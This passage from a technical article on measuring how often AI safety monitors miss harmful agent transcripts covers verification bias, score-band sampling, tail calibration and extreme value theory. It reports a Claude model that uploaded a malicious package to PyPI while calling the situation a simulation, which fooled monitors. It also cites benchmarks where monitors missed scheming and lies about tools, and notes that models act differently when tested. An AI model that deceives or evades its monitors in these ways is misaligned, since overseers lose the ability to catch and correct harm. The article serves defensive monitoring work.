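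Fixing confident misses therefore requires changing the monitor or what it reads. Anthropic described an example in its September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. New offline monitors that Anthropic later ran on the incidents would have missed this one, because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Independent evidence, such as network logs, would help in such cases more than a lower threshold would.

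Some missed harms have no score because they never reached the monitor. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use disabled Anthropic's safety classifiers on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting also switched off the logging that would have revealed the problem. A miss rate measured only on transcripts that reached the monitor leaves out gaps like this.

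### Holding out whole categories

If the company splits its labelled transcripts at random, near-copies of one incident end up in both the training set and the test set. Suppose agents delete the same backups in 20 transcripts. With an 80/20 split, about 16 go into the training set and 4 into the test set, and a monitor that has learned to recognise the incident will probably catch all 4. This is little evidence that it would catch a kind of sabotage nobody has thought of. A better test keeps whole categories of harm, or everything from one source, out of the training data.

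*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, a benchmark built on this principle. Existing guard models have trained on so much safety data that few known failures are new to them, so the researchers trained their own on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They held out seven kinds of failure for testing. They also had a language model search samples of the training data for those seven failures. It usually flagged under 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were wrong.

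Each threshold was set so that the guard flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows results for a guard based on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The last column shows results for the guard with two added novelty detectors, which raise the score of any conversation that looks unlike the training data.

| Unsafe conversations | Number | Guard alone caught | Guard with novelty detectors caught |
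|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types | 784 | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Controlling the user | 1,499 | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 583 | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 1,006 | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 1,488 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 1,458 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The guard missed 9% of familiar failures, but an average of 69% across the seven unfamiliar kinds. The paper's average catch rate of 38.8% includes the familiar conversations. Without them, it is 31.3%. An operator who estimated the spread of harmful scores from familiar failures alone would have made it much too narrow at the low end.

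The guard flagged insecure code and lies about tools less often than it flagged familiar safe conversations, so flagging at random at the latter rate would have caught more of these harms. A slightly lower threshold is unlikely to help much with failures like these.

Novelty detectors helped with jailbreaks and scheming, and raised the average for the seven unfamiliar types to 39%. However, the guard with both detectors flagged 97.8% of safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, while the guard alone flagged none. Using the highest score from five guards didn't help, because their scores were highly correlated.

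Feng and colleagues tested whether training on more kinds of failure helps a guard catch a kind it has not seen. For each held-out type, they trained one guard on the other six types together and six separate guards on one type each. They counted a conversation as caught by the six if any of them flagged it. Both arrangements benefit if a training type resembles the held-out one, so any advantage for the single guard should come from the diversity of its training data. The single guard did much better on scheming and hidden tool use, but about the same on most other types. The comparison slightly favours the six guards, because each was allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations.

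Training on one of the two kinds of deception about tools improved detection of the other, so a company that held out only one would underestimate how often its monitor misses a truly new kind of harm. It should hold out related categories together.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure in general-purpose language models. The benchmark has 1,505 pairs of responses, in which one response to a request misbehaves and the other doesn't. The misbehaviour covers safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming (exploiting loopholes in a task instead of doing what was intended). Across 22 models, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%.

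Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), so part of the range in miss rates reflects how readily each model flags anything rather than how well it tells harmful responses from benign ones. The models gave yes/no verdicts without scores, so the benchmark results don't show which misses were near misses and which were confident ones. When Yang and colleagues asked for quoted evidence, models missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. For sycophancy, asking for quotes made little difference, possibly because the evidence is spread across the whole response.

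They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on safety violations in code. Its miss rate on new examples of that category fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. It would have looked nearly perfect if tested only on that category, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. When trained on all 153,581 of their examples, the model still missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training.

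### Synthetic positives

Real harmful transcripts are scarce, so most teams make their own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 500 transcripts made with a pipeline that Storf and colleagues developed. A person or program first defines the setting, the user's task and the agent's hidden aim. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a transcript, Claude Sonnet 4 judges its realism, and the pipeline revises it until it passes a set threshold. The transcripts include details such as tool errors and recoveries, and the pipeline records where the misbehaviour occurs.

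These transcripts show extreme actions, such as stealing a model's weights or sabotaging research, which may be easier for a monitor to detect than subtler ones. Using a language model to check realism can remove obvious signs of fakery, but it can't show that a real misaligned agent would behave the same way, and it may miss artefacts that the monitor has learned to detect.

Selecting cases that can be labelled reliably also favours easy ones. For specification gaming, Yang and colleagues added a loophole to each task and kept a response only if two experts agreed that it exploited the loophole. For sycophancy, they kept only cases where a model first answered correctly, then switched to a wrong answer after a misleading hint. These rules make the labels trustworthy but remove ambiguous cases, which monitors probably miss more often. If synthetic harms score higher than real ones, the company's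 estimate of harmful scores will again be too narrow at the low end.

The company can also generate benign transcripts with the pipeline that produced the synthetic harms. If they score higher than benign transcripts from real traffic, the monitor is partly reacting to the style of synthetic text, and its catch rate on synthetic harms overstates how well it would catch real ones. The company can also compare the synthetic harms with the few real incidents it has found. No fixed set of test cases, real or synthetic, can establish an upper limit on how often a monitor will miss an adversary who studies it and adapts.

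### Verification bias

Reviewers usually read only what the monitor flags, which leads to what statisticians call verification bias. The reviewers' records contain only harms that the monitor caught, so the monitor seems to catch everything.

Suppose the company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts. The monitor flags 2,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 400 are harmful. The reviewers also read a random sample of 3,000 of the 998,000 unflagged transcripts and find no harm. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm among unflagged transcripts is 0.1%, or about 1,000 harmful transcripts. The monitor may therefore have caught all the harmful transcripts, or only 400 of 1,400 (29%).

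To show that the monitor catches at least 90% of harms, the company has to rule out more than 44 misses. To do that, it would have to read about 67,000 random unflagged transcripts and find no harm in any of them. Even if the monitor had missed only 10 harms, a sample that large would contain at least one of them about half the time, in which case the company would need to read still more.

Each finding in a small sample also has a large effect on the estimate. A reviewer who wrongly marks one of the 3,000 transcripts as harmful adds about 333 to the estimated number of misses. Incidents found in other ways, such as through employee complaints, are worth reading but can't replace the random sample, because people notice some harms much more easily than others.

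Earlier examples assumed a base rate of one harmful transcript in 1,000. In practice, the company can't learn the base rate from flagged transcripts alone, because that rate also includes harms that the monitor missed.

### Sampling by score band

Reviewers can often learn more from the same amount of reading if they divide the unflagged transcripts into score bands and sample each one separately. If they read n of the N transcripts in a band, each harm they find represents N/n transcripts, so

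estimated misses = Σ (N/n) × harms found

where the sum runs over the bands. The table shows what the company might find if it read 1,000 transcripts from each of three bands.

| Score | Unflagged transcripts | Read | Weight | Harms found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 | 28,000 | 1,000 | 28 | 5 | 140 |
| 4 to 6 | 170,000 | 1,000 | 170 | 1 | 170 |
| 1 to 3 | 800,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

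The monitor missed an estimated 310 harms and caught about 56%. Without the weights, the six harms found in 3,000 transcripts (0.2%) would wrongly imply about 2,000 misses. If 310 is correct, a simple random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 39% chance of containing no harms.

The company can also see how much more review a lower threshold would require. Reviewers now read five flagged transcripts for every harm they confirm. Lowering the threshold to 7 would add 28,000 transcripts and catch about 140 more harms, or one for every 200 transcripts. Lowering it again to 4 would add 170,000 transcripts and catch about 170 more harms, or one for every 1,000.

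The drawback is that the reviewers read fewer transcripts from the lowest band, where confident misses would be. They found no harms in the 1,000 they read, but the band's 800,000 transcripts could still include up to about 2,400 misses, more than twice the limit from the simple random sample. One harm in that band would have added 800 to the estimate. The middle band's estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on a single transcript.

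Equal samples are rarely the best choice. If p is the rate of harm in a band, the sampling error of the total is smallest when the number read from each band is proportional to

N √(p(1 − p))

Suppose the harm rates from the highest band to the lowest are 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The best split of 3,000 readings is about 390, 1,050 and 1,560, so more than half should come from the lowest band even though harm is rarest there. The company has to guess the rates at first and can adjust the split after each round. Estimating how far harmful scores extend below the lowest one observed requires a tail model, which adds further assumptions.

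### What companies report

GovAI's 2026 review concluded that outsiders can't assess how effective offline monitoring is overall at Anthropic or OpenAI, the only companies it knew had published information about theirs. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer after later filters discard some of the flags. If a monitor flagged 95% of attacks, the filters passed on half of those, and reviewers recognised 80% of the attacks they read, the whole process would catch 38% of attacks, but the published figure would be 95%.

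OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. In that case, the comparison tests the monitor only on easy cases. It also leaves out any harms that both employees and the monitor missed.

GovAI recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It adds that the synthetic attack figures are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. "Most" is less precise than the share GovAI recommends reporting.

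People read very little of what the monitors process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) compiles the companies' published figures. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those. The monitors flag one to two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week on the company's most-used internal platform. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding transcripts went on to further review.

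A small human team can't solve this by sampling alone. If Anthropic's reviewers read 50 random unflagged transcripts a week and found no harm for a year, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be about 0.12%. In a week with 50 million transcripts, that would allow for nearly 58,000 missed harms. Automated reviewers can read far more, but they may miss the same kinds of harm as the monitor.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, among all the agents' work and measuring the share that gets past both monitors and people. American airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto live X-ray screens. Planting flaws measures the whole process and avoids verification bias, because the company already knows about every planted flaw. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real detection rates, since people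 and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Misses at the first stage of a process can easily go unnoticed, as Anthropic's search for the cybersecurity incidents shows. Anthropic initially scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. An AI agent that helped find those transcripts had overlooked others. Anthropic discovered the omission while collecting material for METR, and the overlooked transcripts contained a fourth incident.

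It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding four out of four is weak evidence that the search catches most incidents. Even if the four were independent, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four 5% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones.

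### How many misses to expect

Judging the monitor only by the misses the company has found is the same mistake as grouping a rank histogram by reference severity. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how misleading this can be. In a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, it compared a perfect forecaster, who knew everything predictable about each outcome, with an "extremist" who had the same knowledge but added 2.5 to every forecast, a bias of 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. The perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with the perfect forecaster's 2.12.

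The extremist wins on those cases because extreme outcomes are partly due to chance. In this simulation, only a third of the variance was predictable, so when the outcome was 2, the perfect forecast averaged only 0.67. The effect fades as outcomes become more predictable. If every harmful transcript contains clear evidence of harm, a good monitor should rarely miss it.

The same thing happens with harm probabilities. In the earlier table of 10,000 transcripts, the stated probabilities implied 11.2 harms, 7.2 of them in transcripts with probabilities below 0.1. If the company flagged everything above 0.1, a perfectly calibrated monitor with those probabilities would miss 64% of harms on average. Some of the missed transcripts would have had a stated probability of around 1 in 2,500, which would look like a serious error in an incident report. A monitor with a high miss rate is not very useful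 at that threshold, but its probabilities aren't necessarily too low.

To test for overconfidence, the company should compare the number of misses with the number expected, using the expected-count test from the section on harm probabilities. Suppose the probabilities for the 998,000 unflagged transcripts add up to 310. If the banded review also yields an estimate of about 310 misses, the monitor's probabilities are about right in total. If the estimate is 1,000, the probabilities were on average less than a third of what they should have been. This comparison groups transcripts by score instead of by outcome, as Lerch and colleagues recommend.

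Judging monitors only by missed incidents also rewards teams for inflating scores. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a disaster gain by exaggerating the chance of one. Similarly, a team that raised all of its monitor's scores would look better after each incident, but reviewers would struggle with false alarms.

For a monitor that gives a full distribution over severities, a weighted score can emphasise severe outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. Lerch and colleagues use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score. On the company's scale, with emphasis on severities of 7 or more, it becomes

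Σ [P(severity ≥ k) − 1(Y ≥ k)]², summed over k from 7 to 10

where Y is the reference severity and 1(Y ≥ k) equals 1 if the reference is at least k and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Every transcript counts, including harmless ones.

Suppose the monitor that put 15% on a severity of 8, 5% on 9 and the rest on 5 or lower is calibrated, so its probabilities are correct, while a second, alarmist monitor is certain that every such transcript is an 8. On the transcripts that turn out to be severe, the calibrated monitor's average score is 1.51 and the alarmist's is 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the alarmist looks much better. Over all the transcripts, however, the calibrated monitor does better, averaging 0.37 to the alarmist's 1.65. The weighted score also put the perfect forecaster back in first place in Lerch and colleagues' simulation.

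*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to PIT histograms. It checks calibration among severe outcomes by restricting the forecast to the same range as the outcomes. In the example, restricting the forecast to severities of 7 or more leaves only 8 and 9, with probabilities of 75% and 25%. The company can compare these probabilities with the reference severities of the severe transcripts without making a calibrated monitor look bad. But a monitor that gave severe harm a total probability of 0.2% instead of 20%, with the same three-to-one split, would do equally well on this check, so the company still has to count how often severe harm occurs.

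## Estimating tails beyond the observed scores

Suppose the company wants at most 10 false alarms a week, or one for every 10,000 benign transcripts, but has only 2,000 labelled benign transcripts. A new benign transcript has on average a 1 in 2,001 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the threshold has to lie above every score in the sample. The ranked-score method from the section on false alarms can't set a threshold that high, because its strictest threshold is the highest observed score. The same problem arises at the other end of the scale if the company wants a miss rate below 1 in n, where n is the number of known harmful transcripts.

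The sample doesn't show how far above its highest score the threshold should be, so the company has to assume something about the shape of the tail. The usual assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima and rare exceedances.

### Peaks over threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method uses only the highest scores. The company picks a fairly high level u, takes every score S above it, and fits a distribution to the excesses S − u. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses above a high enough level approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

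P(S − u > y | S > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail falls off. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls as a power of y. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/β), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, no score can exceed u + β/|ξ|.

The method works best on a scale without a ceiling, so suppose the monitor gives harm probabilities and the company converts them to log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). Of its 2,000 benign transcripts, 100 (5%) have log odds above −3, exceeding it by an average of 0.8. The table shows the harm probability at which the company would have to set its threshold for each shape. Each row uses the β that gives a mean excess of 0.8.

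| Shape ξ | Threshold for 1 in 1,000 | Threshold for 1 in 10,000 | Threshold for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.993 | 0.99999 |

With 100 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could easily be consistent with all three rows. If the company assumes an exponential tail and sets its threshold at 0.88, but the true ξ is 0.2, it will get about 46 false alarms a week instead of 10.

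If u is too low, the generalised Pareto formula may not fit, and if it is too high, there are too few excesses to estimate the shape. The company can refit the model with several values of u. If the resulting thresholds differ widely, it shouldn't rely on any of them.

### Tail calibration

The same idea can test a monitor that gives a full distribution F for each transcript's severity. Allen and colleagues split the forecast of an extreme into two parts and check each separately. The first is the chance of exceeding a high threshold t, and the second is the size of the excess if that happens.

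The occurrence ratio compares the number of outcomes above t with the number that the forecasts implied:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / Σ [1 − F(t)]

where the sum runs over all forecasts, including those for harmless transcripts. A ratio above 1 means that extremes are more common than forecast.

The severity check uses the excess PIT, which is the ordinary PIT applied only to the part of the forecast above t:

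Z = [F(Y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

If a forecast puts 10% of its probability above t and 2% above the outcome Y, the excess PIT is 0.8. Among outcomes above t, the severity ratio is the share of excess PITs at or below a value v, and it should be close to v for every v between 0 and 1. If too many excess PITs are near 1, extremes are larger than forecast. The product of the two ratios, called the combined ratio, should also be close to v. Strictly, tail calibration requires the combined ratio to converge to v as t approaches the highest possible outcome.

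As the previous section showed, a monitor that gives severe harm far too little total probability can still pass the severity check, though it fails the occurrence check. The reverse can also happen, as in the following example, simplified from Allen and colleagues.

Suppose severity is the number of hours it takes to repair an agent's damage. Repair times are exponentially distributed, with a mean of 1 hour for half of the transcripts and 10 hours for the other half. The monitor can't tell the two kinds apart, so it randomly assigns each transcript a mean of 1 or 10 hours with equal probability. The forecasts imply that 6.8% of repairs will take more than 20 hours, and 6.8% do, so the occurrence ratio is 1.

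Almost all of these long repairs have a true mean of 10 hours, but the monitor forecast a mean of 1 hour for half of them, which put their chance of exceeding 20 hours at 2 in a billion. About 45% of the excess PITs are therefore above 0.9, instead of 10%. The occurrence ratio did not show this underestimate because the monitor overestimated the risk for other transcripts by the same total amount. Calculating the ratio separately for each forecast mean would reveal both errors.

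### Why ordinary calibration and scoring rules miss the tail

A flat PIT histogram doesn't guarantee tail calibration. In another example from Allen and colleagues, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of the forecasts, chosen at random, are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the other half from 0 to 2. The PITs fall evenly between 0.5 and 1 for the first kind and between 0 and 0.5 for the second, so the combined histogram is flat. But on average, the forecasts give a 30% probability to outcomes above 0.9, while only 10% of outcomes are that high.

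Real forecasts can err in the more dangerous direction, by making extremes look too unlikely. Allen and colleagues examined 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. A common statistical correction based on the logistic distribution made the forecasts look well calibrated overall, but their tails were too light. A correction based on the generalised extreme value distribution, which comes from extreme value theory, did much better in the tail. The logistic version's average score was still about 1% better, so choosing by that score would have selected the version with the worse tail.

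Formal tests strongly rejected the logistic forecasts at 10 and 15 mm of rain, for both occurrence and severity. They also found some evidence against the better forecasts, with p-values of 0.01 for severity at 10 mm and 0.04 for occurrence at 15 mm. These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the tests treated all forecasts as independent even though one storm can reach many stations.

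The raw weather ensemble also gave zero probability to anything above the highest of its 51 members. If nine runs of a monitor all score below 7, their raw distribution likewise gives zero probability to a severity of 7 or more, so the company has to smooth the scores into a full distribution before it can apply these checks.

Average scores can't solve this problem. A scoring rule is proper if, on average, no forecast scores better than the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that for any proper scoring rule, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score as close as you like to that of the true distribution. Allen and colleagues showed that using several scoring rules together doesn't help. The weighted scores from the previous section emphasise severe outcomes but have the same limitation.

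A monitor can greatly underestimate the probability of catastrophe with little effect on its Brier score. If one transcript in 10,000 is catastrophic and a monitor gives every transcript a probability of one in 100,000, its occurrence ratio would be 10 and its expected Brier score about 0.0001. Correcting this tenfold error would improve the Brier score by only 0.000000008.

### Training for a calibrated tail

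If the tail barely affects ordinary training scores, a developer can add a penalty for poor calibration there. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, using wind forecasts for 124 British weather stations. Their penalty measured how far the combined ratio was from its ideal value for winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5% of observations.

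For a simple statistical model, the penalty improved tail calibration by 65% but made overall calibration 187% worse. The improvement in the tail was still larger in absolute terms, because the model's overall calibration was good to begin with. The average forecast score was about 5% worse. The original model's tail was too heavy, so this experiment doesn't show how well the penalty corrects a tail that is too narrow.

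The penalty has to cover both parts of tail calibration. In the published version of the paper, Wessel and colleagues also tried penalising only the severity part. The excess PITs became more uniform, but every other measure of performance became much worse.

They compared 100 neural networks that differed only in the randomness of training. All had similar average scores and good overall calibration, but in the tail some were reasonably well calibrated and others were severely miscalibrated. Retraining a monitor could therefore change its calibration in the tail even if its usual metrics stay the same, so a company should test the tail of each new version.

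### Miss rates below one in the number of known harms

*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) uses extreme value theory to set thresholds that should miss fewer than one in N positives, where N is the number of known positives. For a monitor, the positives are harmful transcripts, and the relevant tail is the low end of their scores.

The simplest threshold that catches every known harm is the lowest harmful score. A new harmful transcript would score below it about once in N + 1 times on average, so Gruffaz and colleagues lower the threshold by a margin:

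1. Take the K lowest harmful scores, where K is roughly the square root of N.
2. Calculate how far they lie, on average, below the next-lowest score. Call this β.
3. Lower the threshold by −β log(1 − Q), where Q is a chosen confidence level such as 0.95.

This version assumes an exponential tail. If a statistical test suggests the tail has a finite end, the method estimates that end and puts the threshold there. Before setting a threshold, it checks whether the lowest benign score is significantly lower than the lowest harmful one, and it clears nothing if it isn't.

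Suppose the company has 100 harmful transcripts, and the 10 lowest scores are on average 0.6 below the eleventh. With Q = 0.95, the margin is 0.6 × 3.0 = 1.8. If the tail is exponential and β is exactly right, the expected miss rate falls from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000. But an estimate of β from ten scores is often too small, and allowing for that raises the expected miss rate to about 1 in 900.

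The main comparison used datasets on card fraud, corruption among Brazilian public employees, and two kinds of cancer screening, but none from AI monitoring. The table shows results for three of the four, averaged over test sets that each held a fifth of the data. The first method is the rank-based one of Tong and colleagues. The second, which is closest to an ordinary monitor, adds the margin to a single score. The third sets margins on each input feature separately. "Cleared" means the method classified a negative case as negative.

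| Test set | Rank-based: missed, cleared | Margin on one score: missed, cleared | Margins on several features: missed, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud (98 positives, 56,900 negatives) | 0.7, 12,196 | 0.2, 4,038 | 0.6, 4,929 |
| Corruption (86 positives, 60,500 negatives) | 0.5, 783 | 0.0, 150 | 0.1, 860 |
| Unnamed cancer trial (23 patients in total) | 0.7, 6.2 | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.3, 7.4 |

The margins reduced misses but caused a very large number of false alarms. The single-score version flagged 93% of legitimate transactions in the fraud data and 99.8% of negatives in the corruption data. No human team could review that many transcripts, although a company could use such a threshold to decide which ones skip a more expensive automated check.

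On the corruption and cancer data, setting margins on several features worked better than using one score. A company could do the equivalent by clearing a transcript if any one of several monitors scored it far below every known harm. But each monitor adds a chance of a miss, so the miss rate with five monitors could be up to five times as high as with one.

An experiment with N positives can't confirm miss rates much below 1 in N. The corruption data contained 428 positives, and repeating the test with new random splits reused the same 428. With that many positives, a true miss rate of 1 in 5,000 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

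Gruffaz and colleagues present their theorem as motivation for the method, because the theorem's assumptions are hard or impossible to check in practice. It requires independent, continuous scores with a light tail that approaches the generalised Pareto shape quickly. Log-normal distributions, for example, approach it too slowly.

The method is also sensitive to label errors. If reviewers mislabel one harmless transcript as harmful and it has the lowest score in the set, the threshold drops below that score and the monitor clears almost nothing. Using a low quantile instead of the lowest score made the method more robust to such errors but caused it to miss more harmful transcripts when the labels were correct.

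New kinds of harm, such as the insecure code in the study by Feng and colleagues, are probably a bigger problem for monitors. A margin based only on familiar failures would not measure how low these new kinds score.

### Forecasting a model's rarest behaviours

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used similar methods to predict how a language model will behave at a scale too large to test. They studied each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's response to it shows a given harmful behaviour. A query can have a small but measurable p even if no harmful response appears in testing.

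They convert each probability to a score ψ = −log(−log p). If the tail of these scores follows the Gumbel type, one of the three limiting shapes for maxima, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is close to a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the deployment size. For example, suppose the line puts the one-in-100 query at p = 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query at 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in rarity divides the exponent by 1.5, so the one-in-10,000 query has p = 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, and the one-in-100,000 query has p of about 1.7%.

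Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with queries that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off. A baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

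The test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and the largest deployments were at most three orders of magnitude bigger than the test sets. Reaching billions of queries would require extrapolating much further.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated this probability for all eleven models they tested. In one example chosen to show a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

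They trace the forecast error to three sources. Random noise in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may help explain why Jones's method overestimated more often than not. Curvature in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. If the test set is missing a rare, dangerous kind of prompt, the forecast is too low.

To reduce forecast error, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its tail is easier to extrapolate. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in artificial settings designed to include rare, risky inputs, and by a factor of 3.2 on the WildChat prompts. They warn that training against a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of real risk.

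In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure small probabilities with importance sampling instead of extrapolating to them. They altered a model's activations to make harmful responses more common, then weighted each response by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered one. If a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 from the original model and 1 in 10 from the altered one, each occurrence counts as 0.001. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

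Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely response. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless-looking changes in wording could also raise the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of about 7,700 reworded requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%, and the predictions were good. However, the rewordings came from only 309 original requests. If they split the data by rewording, as the description suggests, nearly every original request appeared in both parts, which makes the test much easier than predicting risk on new requests.

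*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers another sampling approach, which combines methods for generating rare outputs with estimates of their probability and error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that outliers in a model's activations can distort estimates of probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, mostly making rare events look too common. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes using a model's internal structure to estimate the risk of failure, without finding any input that causes one. In the center's experiments up to that point, this method had not outperformed importance sampling.

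### Where monitor scores break the tail model

Monitor scores violate several assumptions of these methods. Allen and colleagues prove that, for continuous forecasts, strict tail calibration is impossible if outcomes have a positive probability of taking the highest possible value. This is a problem for severities from 1 to 10, because some incidents get a 10. The company can instead check occurrence and severity at a fixed threshold, such as 7 or more, as Wessel and colleagues do, and use the randomised PIT because the scores are whole numbers. But the scale can't distinguish a serious incident from one a hundred times worse if both get a 10. Repair hours or the number of exposed records would be more informative.

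A cap on the monitor's scores also limits the thresholds the company can set. If 0.3% of benign transcripts get the maximum score of 10, the monitor either flags all of them or flags nothing, and no tail model can produce a rate between 0 and 0.3%. Converting probabilities to log odds doesn't help if the software has already rounded many of them to exactly 0 or 1.

Whole-number scores provide very few points for fitting a tail. In the company's sample of 2,000 benign transcripts, 60 scored 7 or more, 9 scored 8 or more, and 2 scored 9 or more. The count falls by a factor of 6.7 at the first step and 4.5 at the second. If it fell by a factor of about 5.5 at the next step, roughly one transcript in 5,500 would score 10. This estimate assumes that the monitor treats the step from 9 to 10 like the earlier ones, but language models use rating scales unevenly.

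When benign transcripts come from several populations, a tail model can fit the sample well and still predict false alarms badly. Suppose one benign transcript in 2,000 is an authorised security test, which nearly always scores above the company's threshold. A sample of 2,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of these tests. The model might then fit the sample perfectly and predict 10 false alarms a week, when the actual number would be about 60. Fitting a separate tail for each type of task helps only if the company knows the type exists.

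A small change in traffic has a larger relative effect on the false-alarm rate at higher thresholds. In the log-odds example, the tail is exponential with a mean excess of 0.8. If the mean excess rises by a fifth, to 0.96, and 5% of transcripts still exceed −3, false alarms become 1.9 times as common at the one-in-1,000 threshold, 2.8 times at one in 10,000, and 4.1 times at one in 100,000. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the extreme values of two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment, even if the distributions are very close by standard measures.

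### Checking an extrapolated threshold

The company can test an extrapolated false-alarm threshold by counting how many new benign transcripts exceed it. This takes little work, because reviewers only need to read the transcripts that the monitor flags. With a threshold of 0.88 and about 100,000 benign transcripts a week, the company expects 10 false alarms a week. If false alarms are independent, a week with 16 or more would occur less than 5% of the time at the expected rate, but 84% of the time if the true rate were double.

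Suppose reviewers find 14 false alarms. The occurrence ratio is 1.4, but if the threshold were correct, there would still be about a 14% chance of 14 or more false alarms, so there is little evidence that it is wrong. The 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 0.022%, or 22 a week.

How far the false alarms score above the threshold provides a second check. If the fitted exponential tail is right, half of them should be within 0.55 of the threshold in log odds, and there is only a 0.6% chance that 12 or more of the 14 will be further above it. If 12 are, the threshold may still be acceptable, but the tail above it is heavier than the model assumed, so the company shouldn't use the same fit to set a one-in-100,000 threshold.

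A threshold for rare misses is much harder to check. To confirm with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 2,000, the company would need about 6,000 independent harmful transcripts, with no misses among them. At a rate of one harmful transcript in 1,000, its agents produce about 5,200 harmful transcripts a year, and reviewers would have to find them without relying on the monitor.
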